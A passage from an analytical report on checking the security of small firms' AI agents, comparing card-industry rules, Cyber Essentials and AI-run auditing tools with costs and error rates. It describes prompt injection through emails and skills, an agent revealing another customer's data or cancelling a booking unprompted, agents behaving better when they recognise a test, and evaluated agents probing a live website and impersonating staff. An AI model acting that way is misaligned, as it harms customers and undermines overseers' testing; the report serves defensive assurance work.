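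Merchants tend to report better results than acquirers do. Digital Transactions reported that 70% of small merchants in a ControlScan survey, probably from late 2013, said they had completed an annual validation, up from 50% a year earlier. In another ControlScan survey about a year before that, most acquirers put their merchants' compliance between 26% and 40%. Merchants who answer a security survey are probably more careful than those who ignore it.

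Awareness also seems to depend heavily on who takes part. In a survey from about 2011, only 53% of small merchants had heard of PCI DSS, and 57% of those had validated their compliance (Digital Transactions). If none of the others had, about 30% of all the merchants surveyed had validated.

Even the figures for large merchants are uncertain. A study of 25 acquirers serving 1.14 million merchants estimated that 67% of Level 1 merchants were compliant, well below the rate Visa reported. Branden Williams, the consultant who oversaw the study, told Digital Transactions that acquirers may report a merchant as compliant when it isn't, partly to avoid fines.

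### Falling out of compliance

A firm can pass its annual assessment and fail a few months later. Verizon, which assesses companies and investigates breaches, has tracked the share of organisations that meet every requirement at an assessor's interim check. That share was 48.4% in 2015 and 55.4% in 2016 (Verizon, 2017), but later fell to 27.9% (Verizon, *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*, 2020).

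These figures come from assessors' reports, so they mostly leave out small shops that fill in a questionnaire instead. The measure is also strict, because a firm that misses one requirement counts as non-compliant. Still, if companies that use professional assessors have trouble staying compliant for a year, an annual questionnaire is poor evidence of how a small shop operates the rest of the year.

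### Does compliance prevent breaches?

Verizon reported in 2017 that, of the organisations whose card data breaches it had investigated, none was fully compliant when it was breached. This is weaker evidence that compliance prevents breaches than it seems, because investigators look for whatever let the attackers in, and there are so many requirements that they will usually find at least one the firm had missed. Almost half of the firms in the interim checks were not fully compliant either, and most of them had presumably not had a breach.

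There is also some evidence from acquirers of small merchants. Only 17% of acquirers whose merchants had a compliance rate of at least 61% reported that any merchant had suffered a breach. Acquirers with lower compliance rates appear to have reported more breaches, but the number of merchants each acquirer serves could explain the difference. If each merchant has a 0.01% annual chance of a breach, an acquirer with 1,000 merchants has about a 10% chance of at least one breach in a year, while an acquirer with 50,000 is almost certain to have one. Small acquirers may also find it easier to help each merchant comply.

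A better study would compare breach rates between similar shops that did and did not comply. Acquirers have the records to do this, but no such public study appears to exist for small merchants.

Scope reduction depends less on such evidence, because a shop that has no card numbers can't lose a file of them, even if the owner answered the questionnaire incorrectly.

### Questionnaires, fees and fines

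A questionnaire is reliable only if the owner understands it. VikingCloud found that 74% of small-business owners manage their own cybersecurity or rely on untrained friends or relatives, and nearly half admitted that they or their helper lacked proper training or a full understanding of the risk. The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, suggests that some merchants are too busy for technical questionnaires or not fluent in English. Such an owner can leave the form unfinished or tick "yes" throughout, and ticking "yes" looks better in the acquirer's records.

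The PCI Security Standards Council says that small merchants often have simpler systems and less card data, which can reduce the work of complying (*Do small merchants with limited transaction volumes need to comply with PCI*). That is true of a shop that uses a provider's payment page, but it is less helpful to an owner who doesn't know which of the nine questionnaires to choose.

Many acquirers and processors, the companies that handle card transactions, charge merchants a fee if they don't certify their compliance. PaymentsJournal's *PCI Compliance Revenue and Reducing Attrition* argues that many small businesses lack the time or knowledge to comply and keep paying the fee, which doesn't make them more secure. According to CardFellow's *Credit Card Processing, Security and PCI Compliance*, the processor keeps the money, because Visa and Mastercard don't charge for an unfinished questionnaire.

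If an acquirer has 10,000 small merchants and charges the 60% that have not certified £10 a month each, it collects £720,000 a year. It would lose all of that if every merchant complied.

In one of ControlScan's surveys, acquirers ranked "generating revenue" first among their reasons for running compliance programmes, but this is weak evidence that they care more about the fees than about security. American Banker's *PCI Compliance's Bigger Appeal Is Revenue, Not Security* says that all four reasons scored about the same, and that their order was the exact reverse of the previous year's. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said they believed PCI DSS prevents breaches.

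CardFellow offers the possible defence that processors charge the fees to insure themselves against fines that may follow a breach. This would be more convincing if processors set the fee by risk and published how much they paid out. A fee can also prompt an owner to fill in the form, but it does so whether or not the answers are correct.

After a breach, the network can charge the acquirer, but the merchant usually ends up paying. SecurityMetrics' *Staying Compliant* says merchants remain responsible for fines and fees related to any breach. Processors have to pay if their merchants can't, according to The Green Sheet, so they have some reason to prevent breaches. In the American Banker survey, about 60% of acquirers offered merchants some protection against the cost of a breach, partly to earn more revenue.

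The PCI Security Standards Council generally responds to criticism by saying that its standard helps businesses protect card data when they implement and maintain it properly (*Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, 2018). This may well be right, but a standard for small shops also has to work when a busy owner maintains it badly.

### Replacing the questionnaire with tools

Mastercard seems to have partly accepted this. In March 2025 it announced a programme that exempts some Level 3 and 4 merchants from PCI DSS altogether if their acquirer supplies a set of security tools. Mastercard's *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025) lists the other conditions. The merchant can't store sensitive authentication data, such as a card's security code, and must not have had a known or suspected breach of card data in the previous three years. It must also have an incident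 response plan and test it every year.

This replaces most of the self-assessment with software that runs all year, which should help with lapsed certificates. The lamp shop's owner would still have to write and test a plan alone.

VikingCloud (2025) says it is Mastercard's only preferred provider for the programme, and that it manages security and compliance for more than 4 million merchants. It can therefore sell help with both the old system and its replacement. There appears to be no public evidence yet on whether exempt merchants have fewer breaches.

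### A payment provider for agents

The closest equivalent for an agent would be a host that keeps the shop's passwords and access tokens and carries out risky actions itself. To refund a broken lamp, the agent would send the host an order number and an amount. The host would check that the order exists, apply the owner's limits, and refund only the card used for the purchase.

With limits of £50 per refund and £200 per day, a stranger who tricked the agent for a week could cost the shop at most £1,400, and would get nothing unless they had bought a lamp.

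An assessor could check the host once for all its customers. Each shop could then answer a short questionnaire about who can change the limits, which skills the agent has and whether anyone reads the log. An owner who gave the agent a password to the payment account would have to answer a much longer questionnaire.

Card data is unusually easy to separate from a business's other data. PCI DSS is built around one kind of data, the card number, which has a known format and which the shop doesn't need to see. A provider can take the payment and tell the shop only that the customer has paid. However, an agent that answers complaints couldn't do its job if the host withheld all the complaints and the names, addresses and order details they contain.

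The contracts also don't carry over neatly to AI agents. A company that rents out agents can write security rules into its terms, as an acquirer does. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no host to impose such rules, but still depends on other companies for email, payments and usually the model.

When a shop stops handling card numbers, its customers benefit most, because the numbers belong to them. By contrast, even a good agent host would mainly protect the shop's owner. Refund limits protect the shop's money, but they wouldn't stop the agent from sending one customer's address to another or refusing a valid refund. The owner's permissions could allow both actions, and no password or payment limit would reveal the mistake.

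## The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate for small firms

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate of basic cyber security. Most UK firms can choose whether to get it, whereas any shop that takes cards has to follow the card industry's security rules. The government launched the certificate in 2014 for organisations of every size. Twelve years later, about 1.4% of firms with fewer than ten employees hold one. Ministers say certified firms make 92% fewer insurance claims, but there appears to be no public account of how insurers calculated this figure.

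### Five controls and two levels

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, owns the scheme. A company called IASME runs it and licenses other companies to assess applicants. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes the five technical controls that a firm needs:

- Firewalls block connections from the internet, except to services that are secure and necessary.
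- Secure configuration means setting up computers to have fewer weaknesses and run only the services they need.
- User access control gives accounts only to authorised people and limits each person to what their work requires.
- Malware protection stops known malware and untrusted software from doing damage.
- Security update management means installing available fixes for known flaws.

To get the basic certificate, a firm pays a fee, completes an online questionnaire that someone at board level signs off, and sends supporting documents. An outside assessor reviews the answers but doesn't test the firm's computers. The certificate lasts a year. Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same five controls, but a tester also checks a sample of the firm's systems.

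An assessor can notice contradictory answers but can't easily tell whether an owner who claims to install updates actually does. Only 2% of applicants for the basic certificate failed in 2024, according to NCSC (2024). Some buyers don't trust the basic level, and one large property company now requires Plus from new suppliers because it is "not just self-reported", according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

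Fees rise with the size of the firm. The estimates below assume that a micro firm (fewer than ten employees) pays £320 plus VAT for the basic certificate. Cyber Essentials Plus costs more because of the testing. Even one day of testing would add £1,000 at the day rate assumed for AIUC-1.

Reviewing questionnaires takes much less labour than auditing. If each review took two hours and an assessor worked 1,600 hours a year, about 1,800 full-time assessors could review all 1.4 million UK businesses that have employees. The scheme had more than 900 assessors in early 2024, though many presumably do other work too.

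### How many firms have one

Assessors issued 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, almost 20% more than in the year before. A third of the certified firms also obtained Cyber Essentials Plus. These figures come from *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which compares official certificate counts with the number of UK businesses. Its publisher, CyberSmart, sells security services. The last column of the table comes from DSIT's survey, which ran in late 2025.

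| Employees | Certificates | Businesses | Coverage | Have heard of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 (micro) | 16,555 | 1,150,875 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 10–49 (small) | 16,237 | 220,085 | 7.4% | 25% |
| 50–249 (medium) | 9,151 | 38,435 | 23.8% | 56% |
| 250 or more (large) | 4,302 | 8,335 | 51.6% | 64% |
| All with employees | 46,245 | 1,417,730 | 3.3% | 17% |

True coverage is probably a little lower, because one organisation can hold several certificates and the count seems to include some charities and public bodies. The table also leaves out about 4 million businesses with no employees. When they are included, coverage is about 0.8% of all UK businesses.

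In DSIT's survey, 12% of small businesses said they met the Cyber Essentials standard, well above the 7.4% in the table. Some respondents may have been mistaken, since 18% of businesses didn't know whether they held Cyber Essentials, Cyber Essentials Plus or the security standard ISO 27001, even though DSIT had asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security.

Low awareness only partly explains the low coverage. About one in ten micro firms that have heard of the scheme holds a certificate. If every micro firm heard of it and the same share signed up, coverage would be about 10%, and even that is probably optimistic because the firms that already know about the scheme are likely to be the most interested. Micro coverage grew by 23% in the latest year, and at that rate it would take more than nine years to reach 10%.

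Many firms have the controls without the certificate. In the survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas. If those reports are accurate, the certificate would mainly give these firms proof of what they already do.

### Evidence that it works

There is reasonable evidence that the controls work. A 2015 study cited in DSIT's evaluation found that they dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium firms, the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. These studies tested the controls, not the certificate, so they don't show how well certified firms apply them.

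For the evaluation, the research company Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the evaluation didn't measure whether holders suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and firms may not disclose them. The survey also reached holders largely through the companies that had certified them, so satisfied customers may be overrepresented.

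Holders also thought they would probably have adopted the controls anyway, rating the likely extent between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10, depending on the control. If they are right, the certificate changed little. But they may be overestimating their own diligence. In NCSC's 2024 figures, about 40% of sole traders, micro firms and small firms said they had put the controls in place for the first time.

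Counts of reported attacks could be misleading. The evaluation cites an earlier survey in which 50% of certificate holders said someone had targeted them in the previous year, compared with 24% of other organisations. The more likely explanations are that holders are better at noticing attacks or are larger and more tempting targets. The certificate itself is unlikely to have attracted attackers.

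### The insurance figure

Insurance claims should be a better measure, because a claim involves a real loss. NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium firms were 60% less likely to need to claim on cyber insurance. The agency's figure was 80% in 2023 and 92% in 2024. In the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, cited the 92% as proof that the scheme improves security.

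Of the three figures, only the 80% came with much explanation. It is based on 2022 claims and compares organisations that had the same insurance policy, some with the certificate and some without. NCSC credits the 92% only to "research from insurers". DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats the 92%, citing the certificate statistics and NCSC's page about the scheme in a footnote. Without the number of firms and claims behind each figure, readers cannot tell whether the certificate became more effective or the insurers counted differently.

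There is also a selection problem, because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose the certificate has no effect at all. Each year careful firms make one claim per 100 firms and careless firms make five, with or without a certificate. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, the result for 1,000 firms of each kind is:

certified: 900 × 1% + 100 × 5% = 14 claims

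uncertified: 300 × 1% + 700 × 5% = 38 claims

The certified firms make 63% fewer claims, about the same gap the NCSC reported in 2022, even though the certificate does nothing. Comparing firms with the same insurance policy doesn't solve this, because both careful and careless firms can buy it.

Selection alone is less likely to explain a 92% gap, because in this simple model careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. But the two groups may differ in other ways. A certified UK firm with turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of cyber insurance with its certificate at no extra cost, and some owners may forget they have it. A firm that buys insurance separately may do so because it expects trouble. If the insurers' data include the free policies, certified firms would make fewer claims for reasons unrelated to security.

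The wealth manager St James's Place asked all of its more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and NCSC reports that security incidents then fell by about 80%. This evidence is less affected by selection because the request went to every partner, not just those already keen to get it. But it is a before-and-after figure from one company, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

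A new government discount could allow a much better test. If more firms apply than the budget can cover, the government could choose among them by lottery and later compare breaches and claims between the winners and losers.

### What makes firms certify

Since 2014 firms have needed the certificate for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or certain IT services. In the evaluation's survey, 35% of holders said government contracts were their main reason for first getting certified. Applicants also give a reason each time they apply. According to CyberSmart's data for the year to June 2026, the reason was a government contract for 11% of certificates, a commercial contract for 12%, a regulator for 3% and an insurer for 2%. The most common reason, at 40%, was to give customers confidence.

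Large customers could have much more influence. In DSIT's survey, 26% of large businesses said they required suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, up from 10% a year earlier. That would be about 2,200 companies. But suppliers cited a commercial contract as their reason for getting fewer than 6,000 certificates in a year, or under three per company. Some suppliers may have cited customer confidence instead, but most of these companies probably apply the rule to only a few suppliers.

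The government hopes to change this with the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a voluntary commitment for large organisations. According to DSIT (2026), signatories promise to require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. CyberSmart, a founding signatory, describes a weaker promise to require it "where the risk warrants it". Neither version would affect the lamp shop, because it sells to consumers.

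Smaller firms may respond more to money and help. The free insurance is a modest attraction, and holders who took it rated its value at 6.6 out of 10. By August 2024, a programme of free support that began with charities and legal aid firms had helped 525 small organisations, a tiny share of the small firms in the table.

On 3 November 2026 the government announced a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification for small and medium firms (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026). The package also includes free expert guidance (DIGIT, *UK Gov Offers SMEs 75% Cyber Essentials Discount*, 2026). The discount applies to a firm's first certification, and a separate grant of up to £7 million will pay for certificates and support for suppliers that Pledge signatories nominate (EconoTimes, *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber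 Essentials*, 2026). At £1,000 per firm, the grant would reach up to 7,000 firms, or about 0.5% of the UK's micro and small employers.

At the assumed price, the discount would cut a micro firm's first fee from £320 to £80, but the fee would return to £320 the next year. About 85% of expiring certificates were renewed in the latest quarter, but firms that join because of the discount may be less likely to renew.

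### Why most small firms don't

For many owners, even £80 may look like poor value. Businesses in DSIT's survey that had experienced a breach or attack estimated what the most disruptive one had cost them. The median was £0, and three quarters put the cost at £200 or less, though 5% of micro and small businesses put it at £4,000 or more. These estimates probably leave out most of the harm to customers whose data leaked.

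Besides paying the fee, a firm may have to replace old equipment. One manufacturer told DSIT that its machines ran on software that would not comply. The certificate doesn't always save time, and some holders said customers still sent them security questionnaires that were as long as before.

Most firms face no penalty for ignoring the scheme. In The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI worried that the government had offered plenty of "carrots" without "any sticks". But Jarnecki doubted that a compulsory certificate would be worth the cost of enforcing it. New York City's experience with hiring tools supports that doubt, because an inspector would have to find more than a million small firms, most of which have never heard of the scheme.

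### The 2026 rules

A new set of questions applies from 27 April 2026, according to GRC Solutions' *How to get Cyber Essentials certified in 2026* (2026). The rules define cloud services for the first time. Any online service that stores or processes a company's data is in scope (*Cyber Essentials changes from April 2026*).

Firms must also switch on multi-factor login wherever a cloud service offers it. Cybertec Security's *Cyber Essentials 2026 updates* says that firms that don't will fail the assessment, even if the service charges extra for the feature. Firms have 14 days to install updates that fix critical or high-risk flaws. In DSIT's survey, only 34% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates that quickly, so many would have to change their habits to pass.

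The certificate describes a firm's security on the day of issue, according to IASME's *Important Update*. If the owner added an agent the next morning, the certificate would still be valid for the rest of the year.

The changes don't appear to include separate rules for AI agents, but the wide definition of cloud services should cover many of them. If the lamp shop rents an agent that stores customers' messages, the service is in scope and the owner has to protect the login. An agent that runs on the shop's own computer should be in scope as part of that computer's software. Small firms could use more specific guidance. In DSIT's survey, only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security practices to manage its risks.

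### What the controls would do for an agent

All five controls would be useful to someone who runs an agent, but each misses some of the ways an agent can cause harm.

| Control | How it would help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Keep OpenClaw off the open internet | Harmful instructions in an email the agent is meant to read |
| Secure configuration | Turn off services the agent doesn't need | A refund limit that is too high |
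| User access control | Keep the agent out of accounts it doesn't need | Misuse of the accounts it does need |
| Malware protection | Block skills that contain known malware | Harmful skills written in plain language |
| Security updates | Fix known flaws in the agent's software | A new model that behaves differently |

A firewall and prompt updates would have protected many of the OpenClaw users whose installations were exposed to the internet in March 2026.

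Access control is the most promising of the five controls for agents, but it was written for human users. An assessor would have to treat the agent as a user and ask whether it needs to read the whole mailbox or issue refunds without approval. Multi-factor login helps less because it protects the owner's login. Once the owner has connected the agent to the mailbox, the agent can usually keep working with a stored token, without a second factor.

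The controls mostly keep out unauthorised people and software, but an agent can do damage with access the owner gave it. The lamp shop could pass every part of the assessment and still lose £50 to a prompt injection, because its agent is allowed to read the email and issue the refund. The controls wouldn't stop the agent's own mistakes either.

Cyber Essentials Plus might also miss these faults. Its tester might find that the agent is exposed to the internet or needs an update, but none of the five controls requires the tester to send the agent a fake complaint and see whether it pays.

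## Cost, coverage and reliability across the cases

Cyber Essentials and AIUC certificates both last a year, but a Cyber Essentials assessor reads one questionnaire, while AIUC's testers send an agent thousands of prompts. None of the eight schemes in the table combines a low price and wide coverage with a check of how a small deployer has set up an agent.

| Scheme | Price per item | Share reached | What the check covers | How often | Known failure or weakness | Who pays |
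|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | £7,800–£24,200 in the first year (estimate) | At least nine companies, none a small deployer | The agent's behaviour and the firm's safeguards | Tests quarterly, audit yearly | AIUC tests, certifies and insures the same agents | Certified firm |
| Google's Gmail assessment | $675 or $5,400 | Every non-exempt app in principle | The app's security | Yearly | A scan missed serious flaws in one app | Developer |
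| New York City bias audit | Unknown | 18 of 391 employers sampled | Selection rates by sex and race | Yearly | City found 1 problem where the state found at least 17 | Employer or vendor |
| Apple's app review | About $6.50 in staff time (estimate) | Every app in the store | Whether the app works as described and follows Apple's rules | Every update | Nearly 59,000 apps changed after approval to commit fraud | Mostly app buyers, through commissions |
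| npm packages | Free to publish | Every package on npm | Signs of malware | Every version | A worm infected 444 packages in under four hours | GitHub |
| ClawHub skills | About 10 cents a scan (assumption) | Every listed skill | The skill's text and code | Every version | Scanners rarely agree | OpenClaw |
| Card security rules | $1,000–$10,000 a year (a seller's estimate) | Every merchant in principle | Mostly the owner's own answers | Yearly, some scans quarterly | Many merchants let their validation lapse | Merchant |
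| Cyber Essentials | £320 plus VAT (assumption) | 1.4% of firms with under ten employees | The owner's answers on five controls | Yearly | Nobody tests the firm's computers at the basic level | Firm, sometimes with a state discount |

### Figures that can't be ranked

The figures cover different costs. The AIUC-1 estimate includes the owner's time, while Google's figures are one laboratory's list prices and leave out the developer's work. Apple's $6.50 is what a review might cost Apple, not what a developer pays. The card industry figure includes keeping systems up to date, which a shop ought to do anyway.

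The coverage figures have different denominators. New York City's sample includes employers that may not have needed an audit, so it doesn't give a compliance rate. Cyber Essentials looks worse partly because it is measured against all small employers, none of which has to join. Apple covers its whole catalogue but doesn't check how a customer sets up an agent inside an app.

The number of known failures depends on who checks and how. Anyone can inspect an npm package, so security firms find and publicise failures within minutes. AIUC-1 has few holders, and buyers have to ask for the audit reports, so the lack of public failures is weak evidence that it works. Results also vary by scanner. On ClawHub alone, Cisco's scanner flagged 16.74% of skills and OpenClaw's flagged up to 41.93%, according to Holzbauer and colleagues.

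Among the eight cases, only the skill scanners have measured detection rates, and those come from test collections. For the other seven, outsiders don't know what share of faults the check catches.

### Why some checks are cheap and some reach everyone

Prices fall when assessors can run the same test on every item and have little to decide. Google's assessment is the clearest example, although competition between laboratories probably helped. Tests for agents are harder to standardise because the right behaviour depends on the business. A £60 refund is a fault in the lamp shop, where the limit is £50, but may be normal in a furniture shop. An assessor has to learn each shop's rule before testing whether the agent follows it.

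Coverage is high where a gatekeeper can refuse access. Apple, npm and ClawHub control their catalogues, and Google can block an app from Gmail. Few small firms hold either of the two voluntary certificates. A legal requirement isn't enough by itself, because New York City can fine an employer but can't switch off its hiring tool. Card networks can cut off a shop, so their rules apply to every shop that takes cards, but they seldom ask the smallest shops for proof of compliance.

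Reviews become less thorough as the number of items to review rises. AIUC-1 takes at least seven days of professional time per agent on the low estimate, Apple's reviewers have about seven minutes per submission, and nobody looks at an npm package unless software flags it. The card industry partly avoids this trade-off by reducing the scope of each shop's assessment, but that only works for the part of the system that many shops share.

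### Three depths for a million agents

The table below applies the earlier staffing formula, again with 1,600 working hours a year, to a million agents, each checked once a year. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) cites average pay of $125,034 a year for US penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses. The table adds an assumed 40% for taxes, equipment and management, which brings the annual cost to about $175,000 per person.

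| Check | Staff needed | Yearly cost | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour audit | 25,000 | $4.4 billion | $4,375 |
| One-hour review of evidence | 625 | $109 million | $109 |
| Seven-minute look | 73 | $13 million | $13 |

These figures exclude profit. At the rate of roughly $1,300 a day assumed for AIUC-1, a client would pay about $6,500 for the 40-hour audit.

Forty hours would leave time for interviews like those in Kim and colleagues' procedure, which also scores the system against a table of good practice. In one hour, a reviewer could read the lamp shop's instructions, permissions and refund log, and might notice that someone had raised the refund limit to £500. In seven minutes, a reviewer could spot a permission the agent obviously doesn't need, but couldn't send the agent a fake complaint and follow what it does.

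The one-hour review looks feasible for a million agents, since the 625 people needed are about 5% of the UK's AI assurance workforce. But a million may be a large underestimate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), although this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. Spending seven minutes on each would take about 146,000 people, but many of the agents would presumably share a set-up that needs only one check.

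### How an AI tester probes an agent

An AI tester can pose as a customer for hours without a person present. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called AgentEval that needs only the agent's chat window. The agent under test runs in a sandbox, a closed copy of its working environment, so any refund it issues moves no real money.

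AgentEval usually starts with 12 practice conversations to identify what the agent does and where it stops to check something, such as asking a customer to confirm a cancellation. It then writes tests that lead the conversation to one of those points and break the expected pattern, for example by saying "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. Each test starts from a fresh session. A separate AI model, the judge, reads the transcript and marks the result as a pass, a fail or unclear.

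In the lamp shop, such a tester could ask for refunds of £49 and £51 to see whether the agent applies the limit. It could also claim that another customer's order was its own. When AgentEval tried this on a simulated retailer, the agent refused the request but revealed the other customer's user ID, city and ZIP code. A simulated airline's agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. A scan of the agents' skills would probably miss both faults.

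Anthropic released a similar tool, Petri, in October 2025. It tests AI models rather than a particular shop's agent. An AI auditor simulates the users and the environment, AI judges score the conversations, and people review the most worrying ones. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### What an AI-run audit costs

Simple tests cost almost nothing. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, a 2026 paper on testing chat agents, 108 test conversations cost $0.17 and took 12 minutes. By the paper's estimate, one human evaluator would need 27 hours and cost $540 at $20 an hour. The comparison doesn't show that the AI would find as much as a person.

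More thorough checks cost more. An AI agent that checked whether someone had trained a model to misbehave took several minutes and cost about $1 per audit, according to *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). The AI penetration tester in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* cost $18 or $59 an hour, depending on its set-up, and the cheaper version found a similar number of weaknesses. Neither version could operate software through a graphical interface, which would have seriously limited its ability to test an agent that works in a browser.

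AgentEval's tests of the retail agent used about 14 million tokens and took about 80 minutes. If a million tokens cost $1, the tests would cost $14 per agent, or $14 million for a million agents. The seven-minute human review costs about the same and is much less thorough.

But people still have to check the alarms. AgentEval's error rates on the retail agent imply roughly two false alarms per agent. If each took eight minutes to check, a million agents would need 167 staff. They would cost $29 million a year, about twice as much as the AI. The total of $43 million is still well below the cost of the one-hour review.

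The AI's share of that bill may shrink quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report an especially fast case in which the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question in under 18 months. The rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about 3-fold a year on another.

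*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. Roodman's estimate, which tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, is the better guide if auditors can keep running the same tests with the cheapest adequate model. The $14 audit would then cost about $1 a year later. If auditors need the newest models to keep up with more capable agents, Zhu's finding is more relevant and the saving could disappear.

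### How often the AI is right

Lin and colleagues tested AgentEval by planting faults and counting how many it caught. On average, its judge detected 74 of 89 errors inserted into transcripts. The full system caught 28 of 32 agents with a wrong rule in their instructions, but only 17 of 29 with a faulty tool. Its average false-alarm rate was 7% or less in each business tested.

Those false-alarm rates came from a second AI model that could read the agents' source code. The researchers checked by hand the 150 test runs in which both models had found a fault, and confirmed a fault in only 86 (57%). The true number of false alarms is therefore probably higher, and the $29 million estimate for checking them is probably too low.

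*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later tool from much the same team caught all eight planted faults in an airline agent and four of eight in a retail agent, compared with five and two for AgentEval. The tool ran over three times as many tests, which accounts for some of the difference. Among its valid tests of the unaltered agents, 15 runs ended in a "fail", and a human expert confirmed a real fault in 12 of them.

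The AdaT² experiments also compared an AI auditor with the expert directly. The two agreed on 85% of decisions about whether a test was valid. They agreed 99.4% of the time on whether the verdicts on test runs were right, at a cost of about one cent per run. The 99.4% figure is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of the runs were passes. Of the seven runs that the judge had failed, the AI auditor and the expert agreed on five.

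Agreement was also lower in a harder task. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), an AI model decided whether scanners had found the prompt injections that researchers had hidden in skills. A manual review confirmed 52 of the 64 decisions it checked (81%).

Adding AI to a scanner doesn't always make it more accurate. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a small language model added, it flagged 40 harmless skills and caught fewer malicious ones. A stronger model can do much better. The developers of the scanner AI-Infra-Guard report in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that it caught 99.7% of malicious skills and flagged 6.6% of harmless ones when it used Claude Opus 4.6. Guo and colleagues got worse results from the same scanner, but they tested it on different skills and perhaps with a different model.

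A certificate should also come out the same if someone repeats the assessment. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had AI judges grade 30 public agents on an eight-level scale. 27 of the 30 results were the same when the judges saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 were the same when the selection of files changed. The study didn't compare the grades with those of human raters, so even the stable ones could be wrong.

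### Blind spots, recognisable tests and real tools

A tester built on the same model as the agent may accept the same bad argument. Using another company's model should help, but perhaps less than hoped. In the AdaT² experiments, auditors built on models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all disagreed with the human expert on the same two runs. Two runs are very little evidence, but they were two of only seven failures.

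AgentEval and AdaT² can also miss errors that an agent makes consistently, because they infer the rules from the agent's own replies. Suppose the lamp shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its agent always tells customers 14. The tester may record 14 days as the rule and pass the agent. To avoid this, the owner has to supply the real policy, but many small shops may never have written one down.

An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits*, Petri's auditing agents may inadvertently alert a model that it is being tested. An almost empty mailbox or an implausible order number could also alert a shop's agent. The pass rate would then overstate how well the agent treats real customers.

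Some faults are invisible without access to the agent's tools. If a tool silently changes the amount of a refund, the conversation looks normal and AgentEval's judge will pass it. To find such faults, *AgentCheck* (2026) runs the agent against its real tools and alters one tool's response while keeping the others the same. If the agent's behaviour changes, the altered response is the likely cause. In one example, the agent is asked to summarise an invoice, and the altered response contains an instruction to forward the user's data. Code and documents are a poor substitute for such runs. Under the AgentStripes rules, no agent could get above level 2 of 7 on that evidence alone.

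A company that hosts agents could offer testers a copy of each shop's set-up with fake customers and money. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home would have to build that copy or let the tester into a real mailbox, which creates a new risk. Even professional evaluators don't always contain their tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's live website and impersonated staff. The agents didn't get access to private data.

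### Continuous assurance

The simplest way to keep a result current is to save the tests and rerun them after each change. AgentEval allows this because it needs to explore an agent only once and can then reuse the tests. A host could run them automatically whenever it switched models.

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose a more ambitious method. An organisation starts with a claim, such as "our agent protects customers' data", and breaks it down into objectives and risks. It links each risk to tests or logs that keep producing a success or a failure. Software then calculates a success rate for each risk, combines the rates using weights the organisation chose, and compares the total with a minimum score. The result is green, amber or red, and the software can update it on a schedule or after a change.

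Their worked example is a fictitious firm with 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. Data protection scores 0.85 and has a weight of 0.6. Resistance to manipulation scores 0.77 and has a weight of 0.4:

overall score = 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.818

The minimum is 0.80, so the system gets "Green with Exceptions", even though planted instructions succeeded in three of ten attempts in the same example. If the lamp shop's agent paid out on three of every ten fake complaints, its owner would not want it to get any green rating. Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can hide failures, and their method records each failure as an exception that someone has to fix. That could work in a firm with a security team, but a busy shop owner may look only at the colour.

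TAIP also takes the results of the underlying tests as given, so a scanner that misses most attacks would produce a reassuring score. Somebody has to choose the claims, weights and minimum scores. A host could do this for all its customers, but the owner would still have to supply the shop's rules.

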